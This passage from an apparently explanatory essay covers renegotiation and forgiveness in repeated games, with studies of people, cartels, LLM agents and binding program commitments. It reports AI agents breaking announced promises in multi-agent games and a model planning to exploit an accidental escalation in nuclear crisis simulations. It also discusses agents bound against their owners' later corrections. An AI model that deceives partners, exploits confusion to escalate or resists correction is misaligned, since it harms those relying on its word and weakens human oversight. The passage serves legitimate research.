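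The follow-up supports their explanation in one respect, because a second round of communication didn't help when players couldn't rebuke each other. Communicating again was therefore not enough to produce the high cooperation seen with two chats. But the follow-up was a poor test of whether renegotiation does harm. In the original treatment, only 12% of players still chose High in period one by round 20, so renegotiation had little cooperation left to reduce.

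Players limited to fixed messages also made weaker threats before anyone could cheat. They made explicit threats more often than players in the one-chat treatment, in 24% of pairs compared with 18%. But 90% of their threats were to choose Medium, which would still leave a successful cheat with 204 points, compared with 180 for honesty. In the one-chat treatment, every explicit threat was to choose Low. The fixed messages also allowed this more effective threat, but players rarely used it.

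In *Communication and Cooperation*, Cooper and Kühn gave players more chances to reach an agreement by letting them take turns sending fixed messages, in one or two rounds, instead of sending a single message at the same time. The players agreed much more often, but they didn't cooperate more, because they didn't propose punishing cheats any more often. A three-period version of the game in the same paper, which made the link between present and future easier to see, also produced about the same amount of cooperation.

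Free conversation has also outperformed fixed messages in games where people interact with their neighbours in a network. Charness, Feri and colleagues found that free chat before play was very effective in helping people reach an efficient outcome that was not an equilibrium, while restricted messages had little effect. Restricted messages worked well in a simpler network game, the stag hunt, in which cooperating is a good choice for anyone who expects others to cooperate. Free conversation may therefore matter most when people have to resist a temptation rather than just coordinate.

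It is therefore hard to attribute the conflict between the experiments to rebukes alone. People who chat can shame a cheat, but they can also explain a threat, make a promise, or persuade each other that cooperation is worthwhile. In the one-chat treatment, players who promised to be trustworthy were 19 percentage points less likely to cheat, although receiving a promise did not significantly affect the other player. The evidence does show that the effect of renegotiation depends on how people communicate. A second opportunity to communicate reduced cooperation or made little difference when messages were fixed, but increased cooperation when people could chat freely.

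### Renegotiation and the force of a promise

Cooper and Kühn's explanation assumes that people keep an agreement to avoid something unpleasant. Renegotiation may also change how obliged people feel to keep it. Krupka, Leider and Jiang studied this in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* (2021), using a game where one player must decide whether to trust another.

Player A can opt out, in which case both players get $2, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can keep $10 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die that gives A $10 with a probability of 5/6. If B rolls, B gets $4, $7 or $10, depending on chance. B can promise to roll, but must decide whether to promise before learning which amount B would get, and while A is deciding whether to trust B. The promise therefore can't influence A. A also never has a chance to punish B.

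More than 80% of the participants in B's role promised to roll, and they mostly kept their promises even when rolling was expensive. In one treatment, when rolling turned out to be expensive, B unexpectedly got the chance to ask A to pay half of the extra cost. This chance alone made B more trustworthy. B was nearly 35% more likely to roll if A agreed than if A refused.

A purely selfish player would lose nothing by asking, but only about half of those who could ask did. Krupka and colleagues also asked participants how socially appropriate each action was. On average, participants thought B had a stronger duty to roll after A accepted the new terms than after A refused them. Those who believed B should roll in any case were the least likely to ask for a change. Krupka and colleagues suggest that these players expected to keep their promise anyway and did not want a refusal to weaken the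 norm they were following.

The players in this experiment renegotiated because of bad luck, before B decided whether to keep the promise, so nobody was forgiving a cheat. But the result gives another reason why a second conversation might help cooperation. People may feel more strongly bound by a new agreement, whereas the theory assumes that an agreement matters only through the payoffs it leads players to expect.

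People also don't always renegotiate when both sides could gain. Krupka and colleagues describe two field experiments by Rajkamal Iyer and Antoinette Schoar, in which buyers asked tailors to handle a rush order and asked other vendors to cut the price of a custom order. The sellers often refused to renegotiate if the new terms would have seemed inappropriate. Some punishments may likewise survive because the injured player thinks it would be wrong to let a cheat go unpunished, even if returning to cooperation would be profitable.

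### Forgiveness when nobody can be sure who cheated

In the experiments on cheating described so far, players could see exactly what their partner had done, but real firms often can't. A fall in a firm's sales may mean that a rival has secretly cut its price, or just that demand is weak.

People tend to be more forgiving when their information about each other's past actions is noisy, even without talking. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the payoffs the same and varied what players could observe about past actions. Players sustained cooperation with both accurate and noisy information, but with noisy information they used more complex and more lenient strategies, and the leniency reduced the damage from misleading signals. This differs from renegotiation, in which both players agree to cancel a punishment, because here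 each player decides alone to overlook a bad signal.

Communication can also help in these games. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, had pairs of players act as firms that chose how much to produce. Each player saw only the market price, which depended partly on chance. Without communication, players chose the cooperative quantity only about 25% of the time. Collusion became much more frequent when they could chat at the start of each relationship.

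The experiment also varied how often players could change their output. Players who can react quickly can punish sooner, but they have less information and so punish by mistake more often. In theory, collusion was possible only at the middle of the three speeds. With chat, players colluded most often at that speed, but speed had a much smaller effect than chat. Players could not chat again after a bad price, so the experiment measured the value of an initial agreement, not the effect of renegotiating it.

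*An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti, 2016) studied whether players favour efficient or renegotiation-proof arrangements. Its design combined noise with renewed communication, which brought it closer to the repeated games of the theory. According to Bigoni and colleagues, players in a repeated partnership could exchange structured messages at the start of every period. This let them reconsider their plans throughout the relationship, rather than only once as in the two-period games. But structured messages leave less room for the rebukes that Cooper and Kühn consider important.

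### Cartels

Firms use explicit threats to hold illegal price agreements together. Cooper and Kühn quote a document from the European Commission's 1985 wood pulp case. In it, Finncell, the Finnish producers' joint sales organisation, offered to respect the Spanish producer ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere. If ENCE kept its prices low, Finncell would reconsider its sales policy in Spain. Selling more in a rival's home market might be profitable for the punisher, at least at first, so the threat could be easier to carry out than a general price war. The document doesn't establish whether Finncell would have acted on the threat or accepted an apology.

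David Genesove and Wallace Mullin (2001) studied notes from meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and the 1930s. They found that refiners cheated and that the others retaliated only to a limited extent. The refiners used their meetings to discuss whether a suspicious action was really cheating and to adapt their agreement to new circumstances.

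The case suggests that a cartel can survive without severe punishment for every deviation. But it doesn't isolate the effect of forgiveness, because the Institute also standardised business practices, which made secret price cuts easier to detect. A firm that expects rivals to notice quickly has less to gain from cheating, even if their response is mild. We also have no comparable group of refiners who couldn't meet, so we can't tell whether the discussions increased or reduced cheating.

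Cartel records are also biased. Cooper and Kühn note that the records come from firms that colluded successfully enough to be prosecuted and were careless or unlucky enough to get caught. Cartels that fell apart because their members forgave too readily are less likely to leave them.

### Government debt and deficits

When a government stops repaying its foreign debt, its creditors can be in the position of the injured player. They may be able to disrupt the country's trade or cut off its credit, but this can leave it with less money to repay them. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff's 1989 model of sovereign debt therefore lets the two sides renegotiate at any time. In the model, creditors who can threaten trade sanctions recover an amount that depends on their bargaining power. Lenders foresee this, so they limit how much they lend but don't stop lending.

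In real debt restructurings, creditors have accepted losses instead of insisting on the original terms. In 2012, private holders of Greek government bonds gave up more than half of the bonds' face value. But such a case can't show that forgiveness encourages cheating, because a government may default when it can't pay, not only when it would rather keep the money. If the country couldn't have repaid the debt, creditors who reduce it may not be giving up a useful punishment.

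The European Union cancelled a punishment more directly in 2016. In July, EU finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to correct their excessive budget deficits, which exposed both countries to fines of up to 0.2% of GDP. The European Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and in August the ministers agreed and gave both countries new deadlines to reduce their deficits.

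It is less clear that the fines would have hurt both sides, as a price war does. The other governments would not have had to pay them, although a fine could have worsened the two countries' finances and caused political trouble across the EU. Portugal's deficit fell below the EU limit of 3% of GDP in 2016, and Spain's did in 2018, so neither country responded by letting its deficit grow. But both economies were recovering, which reduces deficits with or without a threat. The decision may also have mainly affected other governments, which could now expect similar treatment, and that effect would not show up in the later budgets of Spain and Portugal.

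## Do AI agents forgive after a defection?

In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, people forgave often but cheated less when they could talk again. Researchers now run similar games with AI agents, most of which are large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter describes the rules and the history of play in a text prompt, and the model outputs its next move.

Most experiments measure only an agent's disposition to forgive, which is its tendency to cooperate again of its own accord after its partner defects. They don't measure renegotiation, which requires two agents that can talk after the defection, or whether an agent is committed in advance to a response that no later conversation can change.

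### Forgiveness without messages

In the early and much-cited *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again, just as grim trigger prescribes. Agents told to care about fairness were also unforgiving. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two such agents cooperated with each other nearly 100% of the time, but when one cooperated and its opponent defected, it cooperated in the next round only about 2% of the time.

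Other models of that period reacted to how their opponent usually behaved. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), two Llama models and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first, but against opponents that mostly defected, they often retaliated and seldom returned to cooperation.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a much larger comparison of 25 models over 51,906 trials of 38 games. The games included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without messages. The table gives some of the models' cooperation rates, grouped by the opponent's previous move.

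| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso likens Claude's play to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models' play to grim trigger. But these rates can't distinguish the two strategies, since neither cooperates immediately after a defection. The rates also pool all opponents, including some that always defect and that nobody should forgive. The most capable models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so a gap of four percentage points is weak evidence of a difference in character.

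Testing whether a model holds a grudge requires an opponent that defects and then makes amends. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes such a test in a game with the profits of a Cournot duopoly, where the cooperative output is 3.75 each. In round 6, the experimenters made the opponent produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, and the agent responded with 5, the one-shot equilibrium output. In round 7, they cut the opponent's output to 2.5, and the agent went straight back to 3.75. The opponent's sacrifice resembles penance, so the agent might not have forgiven an opponent that simply resumed cooperating. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) similarly found that models retaliated but were generous, and that they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

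The differences between companies' models don't seem to last. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the prisoner's dilemma tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this badly hurt their results. But in Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company's next model may therefore forgive much more or much less than its last one.

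### Pricing algorithms that return to high prices

Some pricing algorithms return to cooperating after a punishment without communicating with each other. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated duopoly. Each program kept a table of how profitable it estimated each price to be, given both programs' prices in the previous period, and updated the table by trial and error. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both soon returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment.

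*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced this behavior with 1,024 pairs of programs. After one program briefly cut its price, its rival cut its own in 1,013 pairs. Prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs, after an average of 4.7 periods. The first program's cut lost it money in 92% of pairs, so the punishment looked effective.

But a program that cheats can cut its price for more than one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each program's fixed strategy and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained under conditions closer to the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never found these plans.

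The return to high prices wasn't really forgiveness either. Most programs cut their prices the same way after the researchers forced a rival to *raise* its price. In nine pairs out of ten, the two programs' tables led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, whatever had disturbed them. When the researchers matched programs that had not trained together, about 80% of the price increase over the competitive level disappeared.

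A programmer can also write a return to cooperation into the rule. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) punishes a deviation by charging the competitive price but can cooperate again later. Its designers rejected grim trigger because prices could never recover after a competitor experimented or made a mistake.

### Apologies between language models

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, come closest to studying renegotiation. They told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's decision and message before choosing its next move. Their main experiment covered four models and 8,160 such exchanges. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after an apology. The last column covers cases where both had defected,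 and the first figure there is for the agent whose apology defines the group.

| Model | Defector, after a one-sided defection | Injured agent, after a one-sided defection | Each agent, after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79%, 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99%, 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49%, 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always abandoned mutual defection, as renegotiation theory predicts for a punishment that hurts both sides. They forgave less often when a partner had exploited them. In about half of the Gemini cases where only one agent had defected, that agent then cooperated while the injured agent defected, which amounts to a round of penance. The experiment ended there, so we don't know whether mutual cooperation would have followed.

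Gemini 3.1 Pro forgave far more often here than in Affonso's data, where the rate was 0.4%, but the apologies may not explain the difference. When a Claude defector didn't apologise, its partner still cooperated 46% of the time, ten times the rate Affonso found for an earlier Claude model without messages. Much of the gap probably comes from other differences between the experiments, such as the opponents that kept defecting in Affonso's games.

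The penalties determine how often an injured agent must forgive for defection to be worthwhile. In two of the three versions of the game, each agent loses 2 points if both cooperate, while a lone defector loses nothing and its victim loses 10. A defector therefore saves 2 points. If it then cooperates and the injured agent forgives with probability r, it loses an extra 8(1 − r) points on average in the next round. Assuming cooperation then resumes and there is no discounting, defection is worthwhile only if r is above 75%. The pooled rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are below that threshold. In the third version, each agent loses 5 points if both cooperate. A defector therefore saves 5 points and loses an extra 5(1 − r) on average in the next round, so defection is worthwhile if there is any chance of forgiveness.

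In a second experiment, with 480 exchanges, an apologising agent could also take over some of its partner's penalty, much like the fines in Baliga and Evans's theory. After a one-sided defection, GPT-5.5 offered this compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both agents cooperated every time. Gemini offered it in eight trials, with the same result. In the other 22, Gemini apologised without offering compensation, and its partner defected in 18 of them.

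Compensation didn't work for every model. Both agents cooperated in only 3 of the 14 trials where Claude paid, compared with 9 of the 16 where it only apologised. Mistral paid in all 30 trials, but both agents cooperated in just one. The agents chose whether to pay, so we can't be sure the payments caused the cooperation in the GPT-5.5 and Gemini trials. Some failures may also have been misunderstandings, because Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection.

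No study has tested whether AI agents defect more when they expect forgiveness. Ufeoshi and colleagues dictated the original defection, so no agent had to decide whether to risk one. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also writes the partner's defection into the prompt for its forgiveness tests, followed in some versions by an apology or two rounds of cooperation. A proper test would let agents choose whether to defect, with and without a later chance to talk, as Cooper and Kühn did with people.

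Some models would probably cooperate less if the threat of punishment were weaker. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, so the prospect of forgiveness might affect it less.

### Messages before every round

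Agents that can talk before every round can try to repair their agreement after each defection. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models in 19,200 ten-round runs of the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, with messages allowed in half the runs. Across the four games, messages reduced the rate at which agents changed their move between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. They also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

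Messages may have achieved this by making play steadier rather than by repairing trust. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents using the Qwen model changed their move every round. Such an agent returns to cooperation after a defection only because it is alternating, and it will defect again in the next round.

More conversation doesn't always end mutual defection. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents announced their moves in each of ten rounds. One game was the diner's dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill are each tempted to order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game and earned exactly what they would have earned by always defecting. They never established cooperation, although they could make a new agreement every round. Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke every announcement in the first round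 but only 6% in the second.

Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies and found that some treated announcements as promises while others ignored them. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Forgiveness is risky in such a group because a partner may not regard the new agreement as binding.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models have been much less conciliatory in Payne's crisis simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, ranging from surrender to total nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of actions. After one side took an action at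 the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The framing of a scenario could greatly change a model's behaviour. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game it played against other models. With a deadline, its typical peak rose from 175 to 900 on an escalation scale that ended at 1,000, and it won 75% of its games.

Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so opponents couldn't reliably tell it from a deliberate attack. The models sometimes exploited the confusion instead of trying to clear it up. After one accident, Gemini planned to take advantage of looking more reckless than it was. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose extreme steps short of total nuclear war, at 725 and 950 on the scale,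 and accidents raised both to 1,000.

The same models might still renegotiate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every crisis ended with a winner and a loser, so a concession could help the opponent win. Unlike two firms in a price war, Payne's models often had no shared interest in stopping.

### Binding agreements between models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary repeated play with arrangements that commit the players in advance. Six models played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In one arrangement, they could let a mediator decide for them by following a plan everyone knew. In another, they could sign a contract that fixed payments between them for each possible action. The models proposed and voted on these plans and contracts before playing.

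On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in single games without mediators or contracts. Repetition raised the average to 0.59, mediators to 0.70 and contracts to 0.80. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most, and the average rose to at least 0.99 under all three.

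Repetition therefore worked almost as well as a binding agreement once the weaker models had dropped out. But the agents in the repeated games saw only each other's past moves and could not propose to cancel a punishment, so the comparison does not show how much cooperation they would lose if they could renegotiate.

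## Can code that nobody can renegotiate restore the threat?

In Ray's two-period example, both players would gain if they could make the second conversation impossible. They can do this if each hands their decisions to a program before play begins and nobody can change the programs afterwards. The players then cannot later agree to forgive.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

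Suppose both players submit this program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits anything else, the texts differ and player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once.

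*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its name and a general form. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. This lets a player make a conditional offer, "I will cooperate if you will", without moving second.

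Like grim trigger, McAfee's program threatens mutual defection, which hurts both players. But the players can't cancel this punishment. A player deviates by submitting a different program, and the other player's program responds in the same round. By the time the players find out, both have received their payoffs.

Programs can also play a repeated game. Suppose one owner submits a program that plays grim trigger at δ = 0.9, and the other owner's program defects in the first round. Both owners would now gain 20 in total payoff by restoring cooperation, but neither can change the first program. An owner who knows this in advance will submit a program that cooperates. The threat deters defection whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as when the players could not renegotiate.

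The code doesn't have to be perfectly binding. At δ = 0.9, the threat of permanent defection still deters even if the owners override the programs after nine defections out of ten. At δ = 0.5, it deters only if the owners fail to override them after at least half of defections.

### Agreements that programs can enforce

Tennenholtz's method works in any game with finitely many actions. Each program contains the agreed strategy and, for every other player, a strategy that holds that player to the minimax payoff. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish that player by playing those minimax strategies. Players can therefore sustain any outcome they could reach by randomising independently, provided it gives each of them at least the minimax payoff. Economists call such results folk theorems and have proved similar ones for repeated games.

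Players who randomise independently can do much worse than players who coordinate. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give an example in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. If they used a shared coin toss to decide who fights, they would average 5 each. If they randomise separately with the same odds, they do best by each relinquishing with probability 3/8, and they then get 3.125 each on average.

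Kalai and colleagues solve this problem without an outside coin. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1 along with the commitment. The devices that play for them add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, player 1 fights, and otherwise player 2 does. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other can't influence the odds. In two-player games, such commitments can sustain every outcome that the players could reach with shared randomness and that gives each at least their minimax payoff. The commitments are voluntary, because a player can always choose an ordinary action instead.

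These punishments don't have to benefit the player who carries them out. In the Cournot duopoly, renegotiation ruled out an agreement that gave firm 1 only 5% of the profit, because firm 2 would rather forgive firm 1 than flood the market. A program can enforce even that agreement if it floods the market regardless of what its owner later prefers. Binding code therefore makes very lopsided agreements possible again, along with fair ones.

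### Reading the code before choosing

McAfee's program compares the opponent's text with its own, so a single extra space in one player's file makes both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts, which is a more robust approach.

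Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Their model therefore requires each commitment device to respond to the other device itself, not to the other device's eventual action, and to have a definite response to every device it could face.

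The other side also has to believe that the code it reads is the code that will run, because an owner could display McAfee's program but run one that defects, and get 3 while the other player gets −1. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) lists exact reading of source code as one of the theory's idealised assumptions. Today's AI agents are far from meeting this assumption. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code, and someone who deals with an agent over the internet usually can't check which model or instructions it is using.

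A threat can't influence a choice if the other side learns of it only after choosing. Economists have studied this problem in contracts that firms sign with managers, lenders and other third parties to commit themselves. Rasmusen's monopolist, for example, could sign a contract to pay a bank 60 if it shares its market. If a rival enters, sharing is then worth 50 − 60 = −10 to the monopolist and a price war is worth 0. The monopolist would therefore fight, so a rival who sees the contract stays out.

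If the contract is secret, the monopolist may gain nothing from it. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) argues that unobservable contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged when everyone knows both that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent. It also shows that the result can fail without these conditions.

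But the original game may have several Nash equilibria, including one that depends on an empty threat. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, report earlier findings that a secret contract that nobody can rewrite can make such a threat credible. In the monopolist's case, the rival might stay out because it expects a secret contract, or enter because it expects none. A public contract removes this ambiguity.

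### Rewriting the contract

Even a public contract fails to deter a rival if the people who signed it can change it. Once the rival enters, a price war leaves the monopolist and the bank with nothing, while sharing the market would bring in 50. If the bank agreed to accept 25 instead of 60, both would be 25 better off than in a price war, so a rival who foresees this deal will enter.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. If the firm and its workers have the same information and can renegotiate after the competitor enters, the contract does not deter entry. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that courts don't typically interfere when both parties agree to replace a contract.

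Private information can protect the threat. In Dewatripont's model, the firm or its workers may know something the other side does not. This may prevent them from agreeing to cut output after the competitor enters, even though the high output hurts them. The competitor therefore has more reason to stay out.

Gerratana and Koçkesen get a similar effect when the third party can't see what happened in the game. In one of their examples, a bargaining game, a proposer makes a generous or a stingy offer. The responder would like to threaten to reject a stingy offer, but accepting it is worth 1 more than rejecting it. So the responder signs a contract to pay a third party a fee that is 1 lower after a rejection, which makes the responder willing to reject the stingy offer.

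After a stingy offer, the responder and the third party could both gain by rewriting the contract so that the responder accepts. But the third party sees only whether the responder accepts, not the offer, so it can't tell whether a lower fee is needed. If the offer was generous, the responder would have accepted and paid the full fee anyway. The third party can therefore refuse to lower the fee, and the threat survives. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, however, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and renegotiation removes the threat even though the third party is equally uninformed.

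A contract may also hold because the parties can't pay each other to change it. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, *Commitment Value of Contracts under Renegotiation Constraints* (Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, 1993) shows that renegotiable contracts keep some commitment value in certain games where such payments are impossible. The monopolist's contract would be harder to undo if the bank could not accept part of the 50.

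An AI agent differs from a bank or a union because an owner who can edit the agent doesn't need anyone else's consent. For the monopolist, this power alone destroys the threat. Under grim trigger, neither owner gains by editing their own agent alone, but if both can edit their agents, they can renegotiate just as they could without them.

The owners could give the only key to a custodian who must refuse such requests. The contract literature suggests choosing a custodian who can't easily accept a payment from the owners, or who can't tell whether their story about a defection is true. Otherwise, the owners can offer the custodian part of what they would save by forgiving.

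### The DAO theft

Code can also lose its force if the people who run the computers override it. This happened in 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. Many computers keep copies of each contract and check one another's results, so the parties normally can't alter a contract that wasn't written to allow changes.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the bug in its code to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. An attacker used the bug to make repeated withdrawals and took about $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, when all the ether in existence was worth about $1.5 billion.

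On July 20, 2016, most of the network adopted new software that reversed the theft. Buterin (2016), a co-founder of Ethereum, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the change moved about 12 million ether to a contract from which investors could recover their money. This included ether that friendly hackers had removed from the fund to keep it safe. About 85% of the miners, who processed Ethereum's transactions, were using the new version.

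Outsiders reversed the DAO theft without the attacker's agreement, so the reversal was not a renegotiation in the theory's sense. It is weak evidence of how easily two parties could cancel a punishment they both dislike. The theft involved about 4% of the currency's total value, whereas two firms that wanted to end their own price war could hardly expect thousands of strangers to rewrite a shared record for them. Blockchain code may bind the parties to a small dispute more firmly than the parties to one that threatens the whole network.

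The decision also depended on who had influence. According to Fortune (2016), critics objected that some of the people lobbying for the change had put their own money into The DAO. Most people stopped accepting the results of the original code, but a minority kept running it. That version is now called Ethereum Classic, and the attacker still held about $7 million of its currency that September. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin wrote that the Ethereum Foundation would follow the community's consensus and concentrate on the new version, but did not oppose other chains.

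### Off switches and side agreements

AI developers generally want to be able to correct or shut down their models, since a model may turn out to have dangerous flaws. That ability can also make renegotiation possible. If an agent must accept corrections from its owner, it can't carry out a threat that the owner has decided to abandon. If only the developer can intervene, and does so only for safety reasons, the threat may remain credible, but the other side has to trust the developer to refuse requests for forgiveness.

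An off switch weakens a threat of continuing harm more than a threat to withhold cooperation. In Schelling's example of a box that may start a war on any given day, switching off the box ends the danger. But if two agents in the prisoner's dilemma are defecting forever, switching them off doesn't restore cooperation unless their owners also have new agents that will cooperate, or some other way to deal with each other.

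The owners may also be able to leave the agents running and make a new deal elsewhere. For example, two firms whose pricing programs are locked in a price war could launch the same products under new brands and price them by hand. At δ = 0.9, each owner would give up a payoff of up to 20 to escape permanent defection. The agreement therefore has to bind the whole relationship, not just the software.

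A quick punishment leaves the owners less to renegotiate. Suppose each owner pays a deposit of 1.2 in advance, and the code destroys a defector's deposit at the start of the next period. At δ = 0.9, losing 1.2 next period is equivalent to losing 1.08 today, slightly more than the 1 gained by defecting. If the code waited for a month, the owners could agree to split the deposit instead, and both would gain, but they can't split it once the code has destroyed it.

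### Incompatible demands

The most serious objection to binding code is that both sides can use it. A player who can make a threat credible can also make an aggressive demand credible, and the other player may commit to an incompatible demand. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how powerful AIs might fail to cooperate, warns that credible commitments could make conflict worse in this way.

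DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people whose AI assistants each choose a meeting time. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both people get a payoff of 0.

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

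Player 1 can submit a program that always chooses slot 1. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2's program will give way to this with probability q and will otherwise choose slot 2. Insisting on slot 1 is then worth 3q to player 1, and always choosing slot 2 is worth 1, so insisting is better if q is above 1/3. If player 2 reasons in the same way about slot 2, the meeting never takes place, because although the programs can read each other perfectly, neither contains an instruction to give way.

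This outcome is not a program equilibrium, since each player would rather have submitted a program that gave in. The folk theorems don't rule it out, because they describe what happens when players correctly anticipate each other's programs. They also allow so many outcomes that players may easily expect different ones. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 could submit a program that defects 60% of the time if player 1's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If player 1 accepts, player 1 gets 0.2 on average and player 2 gets 2.6. If player 1 instead makes the same demand of player 2, both programs always defect.

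Talking before submitting the programs may not help if each player expects to win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, discuss this problem in Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. In their version, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players could toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each an average of 3, but a player confident of getting 5 will refuse.

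Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players commit to a substitute game in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5. If both dare, they get −2 each instead of −9, and a player who swerves while the other dares gets 3 instead of 1. The players achieve these improvements by agreeing to use an option that player 2 would never choose alone, and by compensating each other. Because the incentives keep the same structure, each player can still expect to win while preferring the substitute. The substitute makes a collision less harmful but doesn't prevent it. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead give the programs a renegotiation routine, which brings back some of the flexibility that binding code was meant to remove.

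### Commitment races

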